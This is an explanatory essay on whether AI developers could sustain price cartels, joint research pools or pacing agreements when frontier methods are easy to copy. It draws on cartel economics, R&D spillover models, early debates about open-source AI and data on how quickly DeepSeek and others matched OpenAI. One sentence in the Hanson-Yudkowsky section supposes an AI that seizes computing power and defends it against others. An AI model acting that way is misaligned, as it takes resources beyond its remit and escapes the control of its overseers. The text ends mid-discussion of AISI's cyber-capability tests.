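# Could AI developers sustain a cartel or a joint development pact when frontier methods are easy to reproduce?

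## The question and the argument, premise by premise

A frontier developer is a firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best AI model is among the most capable at a given time. There are few such firms, and people have wondered for years whether they might stop competing and act as a group. Some fear that a closed group could keep prices high or leave a handful of executives to decide who gets the technology. Others hope the firms will collaborate. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group summary of the part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on collaboration, gives the case for it. When several projects are close to building advanced AI and the first to finish gains a great deal, each has a reason to skimp on safety in order to win. Collaboration would weaken that reason, slow progress and probably spread the gains more evenly.

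Whether such a group could last is a separate question from whether it is desirable. The usual doubt is about reproducibility, meaning how far others can match a result using published or leaked knowledge, at what cost and after what delay. If a firm outside the group can read the papers, copy the methods and catch up, members who hold back will only lose the market to it. The usual reply is that reading a paper is far from enough to let a firm produce the model.

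### Four kinds of arrangement

A *cartel* is an agreement among rival firms to limit competition on price, output, quality or the pace of innovation while remaining separate firms. Three developers that sell access to their models over the internet would form a cartel if they agreed never to charge less than a set price per page of text. They would also form one if they agreed to keep their best models off the market for a year so that their older ones kept selling.

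In *joint development*, rivals pool research, computing power or models. Two developers might build one data centre, train one model in it, and each sell their own products based on that model. The pool can be open, with results published for everyone, or closed to all but its members. Joint development doesn't require anyone to produce less, but firms that share a model have an obvious opportunity to agree on other things too.

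A *pacing agreement* is a commitment among developers to limit how fast they advance or release the most capable models. They might promise not to start a training run above a certain size until outside testers have examined the previous model. Heads of leading developers aired proposals for pacing in 2026. A pacing agreement among rival firms overlaps with a cartel, since cartels can also limit the pace of innovation. It differs from a typical cartel in that members still compete on price and on the models they already sell, and they usually give safety as their reason. Whether or not that reason is sincere, an outsider (a developer that has not joined) can carry on at full speed.

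A *merger* combines the parties into one firm. After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the two no longer needed an agreement that either could break. A merger therefore prevents cheating among the parties but does not constrain outsiders.

### What goes into a frontier model

Frontier models are large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train one, the developer feeds it a vast amount of data, repeatedly measuring the error in its outputs and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. Training a frontier model takes five inputs.

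Algorithms are the ideas behind a model, including the design of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the recipe for the later stages that turn a raw text-predictor into a useful assistant. Data is what the network learns from, such as text, images, computer code, worked problems and people's ratings of answers. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity. Skilled people choose what to try. Engineering know-how is practical knowledge that is seldom published, such as which settings fail at large scale, how to clean the data, and how to keep thousands of chips working together when some break every day.

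A rule of thumb shows how different these inputs are. The arithmetic in the main training run comes to roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A network of 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A competent student can learn the rule in an afternoon, and the design of the network in not much longer. Carrying out the operations takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks.

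A research paper passes on the algorithm and any settings its authors choose to report. A code release passes on more, because it includes the small decisions that a paper leaves out. Open weights (trained parameters that anyone may download and run) give outsiders a finished model to use and adapt, but don't by themselves supply the data or experience needed to build the next one. Know-how spreads mostly when people change jobs. No publication passes on compute, because a chip, unlike an algorithm, can't be used in two data centres at once.

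Developers have always chosen how much to publish. In the mid-2010s, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on public servers, but they only sometimes released the code. Outsiders could therefore learn about new methods promptly and still have a good deal to work out for themselves.

### The argument

With the inputs separated, the case against a lasting cartel or pact can be set out in four steps.

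1. The methods behind frontier models are public, or leak soon after a developer finds them.
2. Outsiders can turn those methods into comparable capability at a cost they can bear.
3. Members cannot exclude outsiders or punish them for competing.
4. Members who hold back therefore lose ground to outsiders, and leave.

The counterargument is that premises 2 and 3 are false even if premise 1 is true. On this view, premise 2 is false because chips, data and unpublished know-how cost more than most outsiders can pay, so few organizations can build the strongest models even when everyone knows the methods. Premise 3 is said to be false because someone can cut outsiders off by refusing them chips or access to the strongest models. Compute matters to both objections because it is expensive and few firms make the most advanced chips. But chip makers and governments control who can buy those chips,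 so AI developers would need their help to sustain a pact that relies on restricting the supply.

Step 4 combines two claims, that members lose ground and that they leave as a result. A member leaves only if its lost position matters more to it than what the pact achieves. A price cartel exists for profit, so a member that is losing customers has little reason to stay. Members of a pacing agreement who think that racing could end in catastrophe might accept losing a lot of ground. But the same fear could drive them to leave if it persuades them that a careless outsider in the lead is the worst outcome.

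It also matters whether outsiders merely match the members or can overtake them. Matching is enough to ruin a price cartel, because customers will buy an equally good model for less. A limit on the pace of progress is harder to upset. Say the members lead by L months of progress, measured at the ordinary pace. They slow to a fraction s of that pace while outsiders continue at a fraction r. The lead then shrinks by r − s months every month and is gone after

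L / (r − s) months,

provided that r is larger than s. With a lead of twelve months, members at half pace and outsiders at full pace, it lasts two years. (The numbers are invented; measured lags are a separate question.) An outsider that lives by copying, however, has less to copy once the members slow down, so its own r falls too. If the members stopped altogether it would draw level and then stop as well. The threat to a pacing agreement comes from outsiders that can do original research at the frontier, and they need rather more than the published methods.

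Even a group safe from outsiders might not hold together, because its members could still cheat one another. A member that leaves also already has the chips, data and staff, so premise 2 is true for that new outsider from the first day.

### Early versions of the dispute

People were arguing over these premises well before there was an industry to form a cartel, often in discussions of open source, the practice of publishing code for anyone to use and change. *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, a mailing-list post apparently from 2001, describes abandoning a plan to develop a general AI in the open. It argues that open source works best when people already understand what they are building (Linux, it points out, was not the first system of its kind), and that volunteers are hard to attract before there is running code that does something impressive. These are reasons to doubt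 that an open project would reach the frontier first, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could follow once someone else has shown that the thing works.

Hibbard was more hopeful in *Open Source AI*, a 2008 conference paper. He argued that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. His evidence was his own experience of writing open-source software, which he called anecdotal. It is weak evidence of how rivals behave when they stand to gain a lot.

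The fullest early treatment is in a late 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom". They discussed sharing between projects because it would keep any one project from getting far ahead.

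Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor in an industry and the others. Leaks narrow it because rivals copy whoever is best, and common standards narrow it further by making leaked information easier to understand and use. Firms can also deliberately limit the gap by owning large shares in each other or forming a co-operative, since they then care less who wins and share more of what they know. He later applied this to AI, suggesting that projects facing a very unequal race could join together, exchange information or buy each other's shares. He expected any failure to come mainly from the distrust that troubles all human cooperation. These arrangements amount to joint development, and Hanson describes no technological obstacle to them.

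Yudkowsky added that competitors share more readily when they expect smooth, divisible payoffs than when each hopes to be first to a single great prize. He said binding agreements to divide the proceeds would make the outcome less unequal, if the parties could create and keep them. An outside force could also cap the power of any one competitor, depending on how well it monitored them and how fast it enforced the cap. He also pointed out that several actors can use the same good design, whereas an AI that seized computing power could then defend it against others. The counterargument now rests on a similar distinction between algorithms and compute.

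His main objection was technical. He thought AI projects would have little to share because systems with different designs store what they have learned in forms the others can't read, so it is usually easier to relearn everything from the raw data. A few general algorithms might transfer between projects, but most improvements would stay with the project that made them. Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always begin with many different styles and then settle on a common one, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups whose shared standards let improvements accumulate. He had already used the example of Doug Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and working hypertext in 1968 but lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson argued that the team's few key insights were not enough because useful tools also depend on thousands of small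 ones, which usually come from a large community.

Hanson has been closer to right than Yudkowsky on the narrow question of convergence. Most leading language models are now variants of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and techniques that work in one laboratory often work in others. Yudkowsky was right that developers can't simply move learned content between networks of different shapes, but they can get around this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The two models can have entirely different internals as long as both produce text. This evidence strengthens premise 1 and partly supports premise 2. But Hanson also argued that progress comes from thousands of small insights, which would make frontier methods harder to reproduce for anyone who had to rediscover them alone.

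Hanson also suggested that if every project agreed the danger was very serious, each would isolate and test its systems and slow down enough to keep track of them. Yudkowsky answered that caution would not help without mathematics that nobody yet had. Shulman (2011), following the philosopher David Chalmers, wrote that humanity might choose to restrict and slow advanced AI. But he added that a lead in the technology could bring overwhelming military advantage, and that an arms race changes each state's incentives. In such a race the outsider is another country, which a promise among firms doesn't bind.

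Participants in an online forum debated whether open code spreads power evenly in about the end of 2010. (One of them mentions LibreOffice's split from the office software OpenOffice as very recent, and readers of a Linux news site were discussing the split that October in *The OpenOffice fork is officially here (Computerworld)* (2010).) The first argued that publishing the source code of an almost finished general AI would be disastrous, because many parties, instead of one, would then decide whether it was safe to switch on, and the hastiest would win. Another replied that shared code is an equalising force, since it makes it less likely that anyone gets far ahead and stays there.

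The answer to that was a list of conditions. Sharing code would equalise power only if:

- no AI ever reached a point of explosive self-improvement;
- enforcement of sharing was good enough that no bad organisation could add secret refinements to the common code;
- competing AIs stayed in a stable balance of power at every stage;
- no one could make an AI stronger by letting its goals become less stable.

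The writer gave these conditions probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.002, or one in five hundred, if the conditions are independent. The individual figures are guesses, and the defender of openness rejected most of the analysis. But the defender was, if anything, more pessimistic about secret refinements, and was surprised that anyone could put the chance of some organisations keeping their code secret as low as 0.8. So both expected some developers to use shared work while withholding their own additions. In that case, Premise 1 holds only for older methods, and the leaders keep an advantage from whatever they have not yet published.

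The LibreOffice case was meant to illustrate a right of exit. Its developers feared what Oracle, the new owner of OpenOffice, would do, so they took the code and left. If the holders of an open program try to exploit their customers, the customers can switch to a new version made by someone else. This is a good argument against cartels wherever code is all that anyone needs, as with an office suite, which runs on a home computer. But people who leave to train a frontier model also need a data centre.

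Elsewhere on the forum, people were divided in the same way over secrecy. One writer estimated that learning patterns from data was about 80% of the technical problem, and thought it was a fantasy to try to hide it because versions of it would be in every phone. Another commenter pointed out that machine intelligence would probably begin on its makers' own servers, where trade secrets protect it better than patents because they need no lawyers and never expire. Both were partly right. The general techniques did spread, and the strongest commercial models do mostly run on machines that customers don't control.

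A later exchange mentions a "cartel" while discussing whether one AI project could hoard its discoveries and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. It dates from a time when a participant could still guess that DeepMind had the largest computing budget of any AI project. A critic of the idea thought AI progress depended more on computing power, energy, data and other software than on rare, brilliant individuals talking to each other. The critic conceded that if such people still drove most progress when AI had come to dominate the economy, a well-coordinated cartel of them could conceivably gain the advantage. The critic was describing a cartel of researchers rather than firms, and thought its main condition was false.

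The disagreement over whether talent or compute is the scarce input matters because it determines what a closed group must hold on to. If talent is scarce, the group must keep its people, who can resign. If compute is scarce, it must keep its capital, and the critic thought no single project could own more compute than all others combined unless it already accounted for a large part of the world's spending. The critic said a project that large would amount to a coalition of states.

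The defender of hoarding argued that coalitions of any sort have trouble keeping secrets. One company can, with effort, keep its secrets from the rest of the economy, but a broad alliance includes far more people, some of whom will leak or sell what they know. A determined rival can then use the alliance's research without contributing anything. To prevent this, the allies would have to limit their secrets to a few people, perhaps the chief executives and boards. Members of a pact therefore have reason to admit every capable developer, so that fewer outsiders remain, but also to keep the pact small enough to protect its secrets.

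## What holds a cartel together, and when rivals gain from joint research

Cartels in salt, sugar and steel had to deal with cheats and newcomers, and economists have a fairly precise account of when such agreements hold. As Stigler pointed out in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the few sellers in an industry would make the most money by acting together as a monopolist. He argued that they often can't because they have to agree on terms, catch anyone who breaks them and make cheating unprofitable, and that most of the difficulty is in catching cheats.

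### Agreeing, detecting and punishing

Cartel members have to agree on much more than a single price. Buyers differ in how much they order and how urgently they need it, so the most profitable scheme would have an almost endless list of prices, and members have to settle for a simpler one. Developers selling access to their models would need to agree on terms for several model sizes, monthly subscriptions and bulk discounts, and revise them whenever someone released a new model.

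Once the terms are set, any member that can secretly break them earns more than one that keeps them. Stigler thought a cheat's safety depends on how many customers it cuts prices for. If a rival has a probability p of hearing about any one secret discount, the probability that it hears of at least one out of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Even if p is 0.01, this comes to 63% for a hundred customers and over 99.99% for a thousand. A cartel can therefore maintain its price for small buyers while its members secretly undercut one another for large ones. Developers could easily monitor each other's published subscription prices, but not a private contract with a multinational bank. A seller can also disguise a discount by keeping the price the same and improving features such as speed or usage limits.

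Cartel members often have to infer cheating from lost business, which can also have innocent causes. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates this with a friendly game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since an honest die would produce at least 20 losses about one time in twelve. If the player loses 400 rounds out of 1,000, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

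Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take from one rival before the rival grew suspicious. With two sellers, 20 buyers and a 95% chance that each buyer returns to its usual seller, the price-cutter can gain 6.9% of average sales. With 400 buyers it can gain only 1.5%, because random fluctuations are proportionally smaller in a large group. If buyers return only 80% of the time, the gain with 20 buyers rises to 12.6%. The gain from each rival barely changes with the number of rivals, so a price-cutter with more rivals gains more in total.

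In Stigler's account, the other members punish a cheat mildly, by matching its lower price so that it loses its advantage. If they are slow to notice cheating, they have to keep the cartel's price close to the competitive one so that members gain little by undercutting it. He thought fixed market shares worked best, with members that sell more than their share paying those that sell less, but noted that these payments leave evidence for the antitrust authorities.

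### The condition for a stable cartel

Later economists treated the problem as a repeated game, in which firms compete over many periods and can respond to each other's past actions. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives the simplest version. Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost. They keep the price high, earn a total profit of π per period and divide it equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns π by itself. From the next period on, all the firms sell at cost and earn nothing.

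The result depends on how much firms care about the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar of profit next period. A firm that can borrow and lend at interest rate R has δ = 1/(1 + R). Keeping to the agreement is then worth

(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)],

while cheating is worth π. No firm gains by cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain a cartel, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.90. Each extra member makes a cartel harder to sustain because every firm gets a smaller share by keeping to the agreement and can take customers from more rivals by cheating. The total profit π cancels out, so in this model a cartel in a large market is no harder to sustain than one in a small market, provided that profits come in steadily.

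Slow detection makes the condition stricter. If the other firms need k periods to react, the cheat collects the whole profit k times, which is worth π(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this condition for two firms, and the same steps work for any number. Four developers with a discount factor of 0.95 can sustain a cartel if they take five periods to react to cheating (0.95⁵ is 0.77, above the required 0.75), but not if they take six (0.74). If a period is three months, they have fifteen months to react.

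The condition also gets stricter if outsiders can catch up. Suppose that in each period there is a probability h that an outsider succeeds and permanently ends the cartel's profits. A firm then has to multiply next period's profit by the chance that there will be any, so δ(1 − h) takes the place of δ. For the four developers, with a one-period reaction time, the requirement is

0.95 × (1 − h) ≥ 0.75.

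With h = 0.20 the left side is 0.76 and the cartel just holds. Raising h to 0.25 lowers the left side to 0.71, and the cartel fails before any outsider has arrived because the members have too little future profit left to lose.

A cartel can also hold when its members expect it to end. If an outsider has a 20% chance of succeeding each quarter (h = 0.20), the chance of success within a year is 59%, yet the agreement is still worth keeping until then. But at that rate, members must be able to detect cheating very quickly. The table below gives the largest h that a cartel can withstand at a discount factor of 0.95.

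| Members | Rivals react after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| 4 | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 | 12% | 4% | fails even with no outsiders |

These figures assume that the outsider stays. Ivaldi and colleagues also consider an entrant that wipes out the cartel's profit for one period and then leaves. Their formula, extended to four firms, implies that a cartel with a discount factor of 0.95 holds even if such an entrant appears in 84% of periods, compared with 21% when the entrant stays. An outsider that copies last year's model and then falls behind therefore does much less damage to a cartel than one that catches up for good.

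Equal shares are a favourable case too. A member with a fraction s of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so the smallest member is the most tempted to cheat. If one of the four developers has only a tenth of the market, it needs 0.90, and the largest h it will put up with drops from 21% to about 5%. (Market shares usually reflect deeper differences in cost or quality, as Ivaldi and colleagues warn, so the members couldn't always cure this by handing the small firm more customers.)

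Growth has the opposite effect, since it makes tomorrow's profit larger than today's. Steady growth of a little over 5% per period would sustain the four-firm cartel at h = 0.25, but a growing market also attracts entrants, so h wouldn't stay at 0.25. Temporary booms also weaken a cartel. Rotemberg and Saloner found that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high, because the cheat gains unusually much now and loses only the ordinary amount later. Large, rare orders create the same temptation, and Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the United States government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among the sellers.

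### What the condition takes for granted

The model's most important assumption is that the other members can still punish a cheat later, because whoever undercuts the cartel today faces the same rivals on equal terms tomorrow. If cheating wins a lasting advantage, the threat of a later price war is a weaker deterrent, and in a race whose winner nobody can punish afterwards it is no deterrent at all. Ivaldi and colleagues argue similarly that in innovative markets, a firm that expects to leap ahead of its rivals has less to gain from continued collusion, and the rivals have less power to hurt it. By this reasoning, a price cartel would be hard to sustain in AI, where new models regularly displace old ones, even without outsiders.

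The model also assumes that a cheating developer can serve the whole market immediately. A developer with no spare chips couldn't do that, so it would gain less by cutting its price. But if its rivals were also short of chips, their threat to flood the market with cheap service would be less convincing. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

Finally, the condition shows only that collusion is possible. Firms patient enough to sustain a monopoly price could also keep competing, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't predict which they will do.

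When firms can't see each other's prices, a firm that loses sales can't tell whether a rival cheated or demand was weak. Stigler took the price wars that follow as a sign that the cartel had failed, but Edward Green and Robert Porter argued in 1984 that such wars could sustain it. In a simplified version of their model, two firms start a price war of limited length whenever either fails to sell anything, whether or not anybody cheated. The wars reduce profits, but without them each firm would cheat and blame weak demand. Even with price wars, the cartel can't last if weak demand alone would leave the firms without sales more than half the time.

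### How long real cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the evidence on price-fixing and market-sharing agreements among private firms and finds that cartels lasted about five years on average. The averages in the separate samples range from 3.7 to 10 years, and the highest is for a group of legal Japanese export cartels that had active government support.

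Cartel lifetimes vary widely around the average. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year and about twice as many lasted between four and six. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, ran from January to November 1990 and collapsed because a major producer wouldn't cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down. These separate clusters of short and long lives suggest that only some industries can support a cartel. If every cartel faced a constant 20% risk of collapse each year, the average would also be five years, but the lifetimes wouldn't form separate clusters.

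Levenstein and Suslow also compared 19 detailed case studies, covering 50 periods of collusion, to find out why cartels ended. Entry by outsiders was the main cause in just over a third of the periods. Bargaining failures, such as disputes over how to divide the market after conditions changed, ended about a quarter. Wars ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three periods, or less than 10%.

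That result is surprising if Stigler was right that cheating is the main danger, and it differs from the results in larger statistical samples. In four such samples, cheating and disagreement together accounted for 24% to 59% of collapses, and entry and substitute products for 16% to 41%. Part of the gap comes from how researchers label the causes. The larger samples have a single category for cheating and failed bargaining. In the case studies, the two together come to roughly a third, about the same as entry. Outsiders also caused some of the bargaining failures, because Levenstein and Suslow counted it as a bargaining failure when a cartel invited an entrant to join and could not agree on its quota.

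None of these samples is random. Prosecutors chose some of the cartels, and the case studies tend to cover industries with long or interesting histories and surviving records. The cartels in the 19 case studies lasted a mean of fourteen years but a median of six, because a few lasted for generations. Undiscovered cartels are missing. Levenstein and Suslow also left out cartels run by states, such as the oil exporters' group OPEC, because their members want more than profit and have other ways to enforce an agreement. So the figures are a better guide to a price agreement among AI companies than to one that includes governments.

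The case studies show how much cartels depend on keeping outsiders out. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, with considerable ingenuity and some help from state governments. Each attempt failed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt. Merchant shipping cartels did better. In a typical fight, they halved their prices for about three months on the routes a newcomer had chosen, which was often enough to drive off small firms with little money. Other cartels got governments to pass regulations or impose tariffs against their competitors.

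Entry also becomes more likely as a cartel ages (in terms of the model, h rises), because high prices give outsiders a reason to enter and time to prepare. Levenstein and Suslow cite an argument by the economist Jonathan Baker that cartel members are slower than newcomers to adopt innovations. If that holds for AI, an agreement to hold back better models would leave those improvements for an outsider to exploit.

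Successful cartels monitored their members closely and used milder remedies than price wars. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, senior executives known as "the masters" set the broad terms, and lower-ranking "sherpas" handled the details. Members exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had sold less. This resembles the system of shares and compensation that Stigler had recommended thirty years earlier. It works for a standard chemical that members can measure in tonnes, but AI developers would find it harder to agree on what to measure.

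In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) estimated how various features changed a cartel's risk of ending. The risk of ending from any cause rose significantly after 1995, when authorities stepped up enforcement against international cartels. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that cartels with a plan for sharing out changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. This counts against the idea that price wars keep cartels together, although a cartel may retaliate because it is already in trouble. They also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not, so a member that badly needs cash this year may break an agreement that suits everyone else.

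A cartel doesn't necessarily collapse when one member leaves. In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that cartels with more firms joining and leaving had a lower risk of breaking down. The firms most likely to join and leave were small members of large cartels. According to the general argument against a lasting AI cartel, members eventually lose ground and leave, but the effect depends heavily on which members leave, and a group of four could hardly ignore losing one.

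### When rivals gain from joint research

Members of a joint development pact, unlike those of a cartel, may want to do more together rather than less. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when two competing firms would do more research as partners than as rivals. This depends on the spillover β, the share (from 0 to 1) of one firm's research benefit that the other gets without paying for it.

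In their model the two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as total output Q rises, according to a − bQ. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. If firm 1 does an amount x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's cost per unit is

A − x₁ − βx₂,

where A is the cost with no research at all. Research itself costs γx²/2, so each extra bit is dearer than the last. The firms choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. If they compete in production, firm 1 ends up making

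q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

The term (2β − 1)x₂ is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. That research helps firm 1 by leaking to it and hurts it by making firm 2 a stronger competitor. The two effects cancel at β = 0.5. When β is lower, the research harms firm 1 on balance, so partners who care about their combined profit do less of it than rivals would. When β is higher, the research benefits firm 1 on balance. Rivals then do too little because neither counts the benefit to the other, and partners do more.

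This example uses d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas with invented values (a = 300, A = 200, b = 1 and γ = 3) to show the size of the effect.

| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.1 | Research per firm, β = 0.9 | Total output, β = 0.1 | Total output, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in research and production | 16.7 | 9.6 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Cooperate in research only | 9.0 | 19.2 | 73.2 | 91.0 |
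| Cooperate in both | 10.2 | 22.6 | 55.6 | 71.5 |

When research is easy to copy, firms that cooperate only on research do twice as much of it as rivals and also sell more, but when it is hard to copy, they do about half as much as rivals. Firms that cooperate on both research and production do the most research when copying is easy, because they keep more of what it earns. They also restrict output, as any cartel would, so customers get less than they would from research-only partners.

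D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also compared each arrangement with what would be best for society. All of them produce too little research and too little output. When spillovers are large, cooperation in both research and output comes closest to the best level of research, while cooperation in research alone comes closest to the best level of output. When spillovers are small, full competition comes closest on both, a result corrected in an erratum (D'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990) because the original paper had an inequality the wrong way round.

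The erratum also lists what makes spillovers large. General, early-stage research leaks more than work on a specific product, and improvements pass more easily between standardised products. The agreement also matters, since partners who share a laboratory may bring β close to 1 among themselves while less reaches everyone else. AI training methods fit the first two conditions reasonably well, because they tend to be general and apply to similar networks. The details of a commercial AI product fit them less well.

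Firms can do some research jointly and some alone. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that run joint and private projects at the same time. The joint share lies between 20% and 80% of their research and rises with spillovers. Information from the joint work also makes the private work more productive. So a developer might willingly pool research on how to train models more cheaply while keeping its work on products to itself.

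### Easy copying affects the two kinds of pact differently

Together, the two simple models suggest that easy copying weakens a cartel that limits output but strengthens the case for joint research. This is an inference that nobody has tested on AI developers. Copying helps outsiders catch up, which raises h and leaves cartel members with less future profit to protect. It also raises β, so rivals working separately leave more useful research undone.

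D'Aspremont and Jacquemin model an industry with only two firms, both of which can join the agreement. But if an AI developer outside the pool can copy its results for free, the members pay for research that strengthens a competitor, and they have no reason to count its gain as their own. Joint research therefore makes most sense when the members are the firms that would otherwise copy one another. That favours broad membership, or research whose results members can use sooner or better than outsiders can.

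Partners in a research pact can also gain by cheating. In the example with β = 0.9, each partner earns about 1,517, compared with 1,416 if they compete. But a partner that secretly cut its research from 19.2 to 10.3 while the other kept its promise would earn about 1,624. If they faced the same choice every period, and cheating ended the partnership for good, they would need a discount factor of about 0.52 to keep cooperating, slightly more than the 0.50 that two firms need for a price cartel. However, research partners can put the work in one laboratory, where it is easier to see whether each is contributing.

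Joint research would not necessarily slow AI down. Bostrom's case for collaboration assumes a race to finish first, but d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model has no single prize to race for. In that model, partners do more research than they would alone when spillovers are large. If developers pooled their work because it was easy to copy, they could well make faster progress, unless they also agreed to a limit on that progress and enforced it, as a cartel must.

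## How quickly outsiders reproduce frontier AI

The effect of copying on a cartel or a research pool depends on how easy copying is, and "copying" can mean four things of very different difficulty. An outsider may understand a method, which means knowing what the leaders did and why it works. It may repeat a published result, usually with a small model. It may build a model as good as one the leaders released some time ago. Or it may match the leaders' best current model, which they may not have released.

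Premise 1, that methods are public or soon leak, concerns whether outsiders understand how frontier models are built. Premise 2 concerns whether they can afford to build models of comparable capability. They would have to match last year's models if the pact is a cartel that still sells them, or the present frontier if it is a pacing agreement.

### Reasoning models after o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI's announcement explained the general method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer.

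That showed rivals where to look, but OpenAI didn't publish the training algorithm, the training problems, how it graded attempts or the model's size. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Outsiders had to find out for themselves which of several plausible designs worked.

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of a model called R1 and a paper on its training. DeepSeek took a large model it had released a month earlier, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, generated a batch of attempts at each problem, and reinforced the attempts that did better than their batch's average. It had published this algorithm in early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1. This training alone raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from about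 16% to 71%. Worked examples and further rounds of training raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek had also tried two more complicated methods, grading each step of the reasoning separately and searching through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves, but had little success with either.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts DeepSeek's R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview, because R1 reached several benchmark scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. R1 also seems to have taken less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

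DeepSeek took only four months, but besides OpenAI's announcement it already had a strong general model, a suitable algorithm and a lot of chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, a figure from an unconfirmed estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. He thought R1 fitted a known trend in which the cost of a given quality of model falls about fourfold a year. The new development, in his view, was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier. On that account, R1 supports premise 2 only for one unusually well-equipped outsider.

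DeepSeek released its weights and described its recipe, but it kept back the training data and code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the missing parts. Within days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on a simple number game for less than $30. Matching DeepSeek's full result was harder. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported on a training system called DAPO. When they applied DeepSeek's algorithm in the obvious way to a model with 32 billion parameters, it scored 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of that size. They reached 50% only after several fixes, such as dropping problems that the model always solved or always failed. They published the details, which left other groups less to work out for themselves.

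Outsiders still trailed OpenAI's latest work. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 appeared, and released it in April 2025. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scored 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, while o3 scored 147.

Reasoning models were probably also an easy case. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. The analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. A new technique is cheapest to copy before its inventor has spent heavily on it. American developers put about a twentieth of their compute into reinforcement learning and related methods in early 2024 and more than half by late 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.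 Anyone trying to repeat what DeepSeek did with R1 would now have to match much more spending.

### Measuring the lag

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test an open model and most of the strongest open models come from outsiders. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that model. To allow for noise in the scores, it re-estimates them many times from random samples of the data, and it treats an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these trials.

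The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skill for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a non-specialist could manage to ones that take an expert with ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

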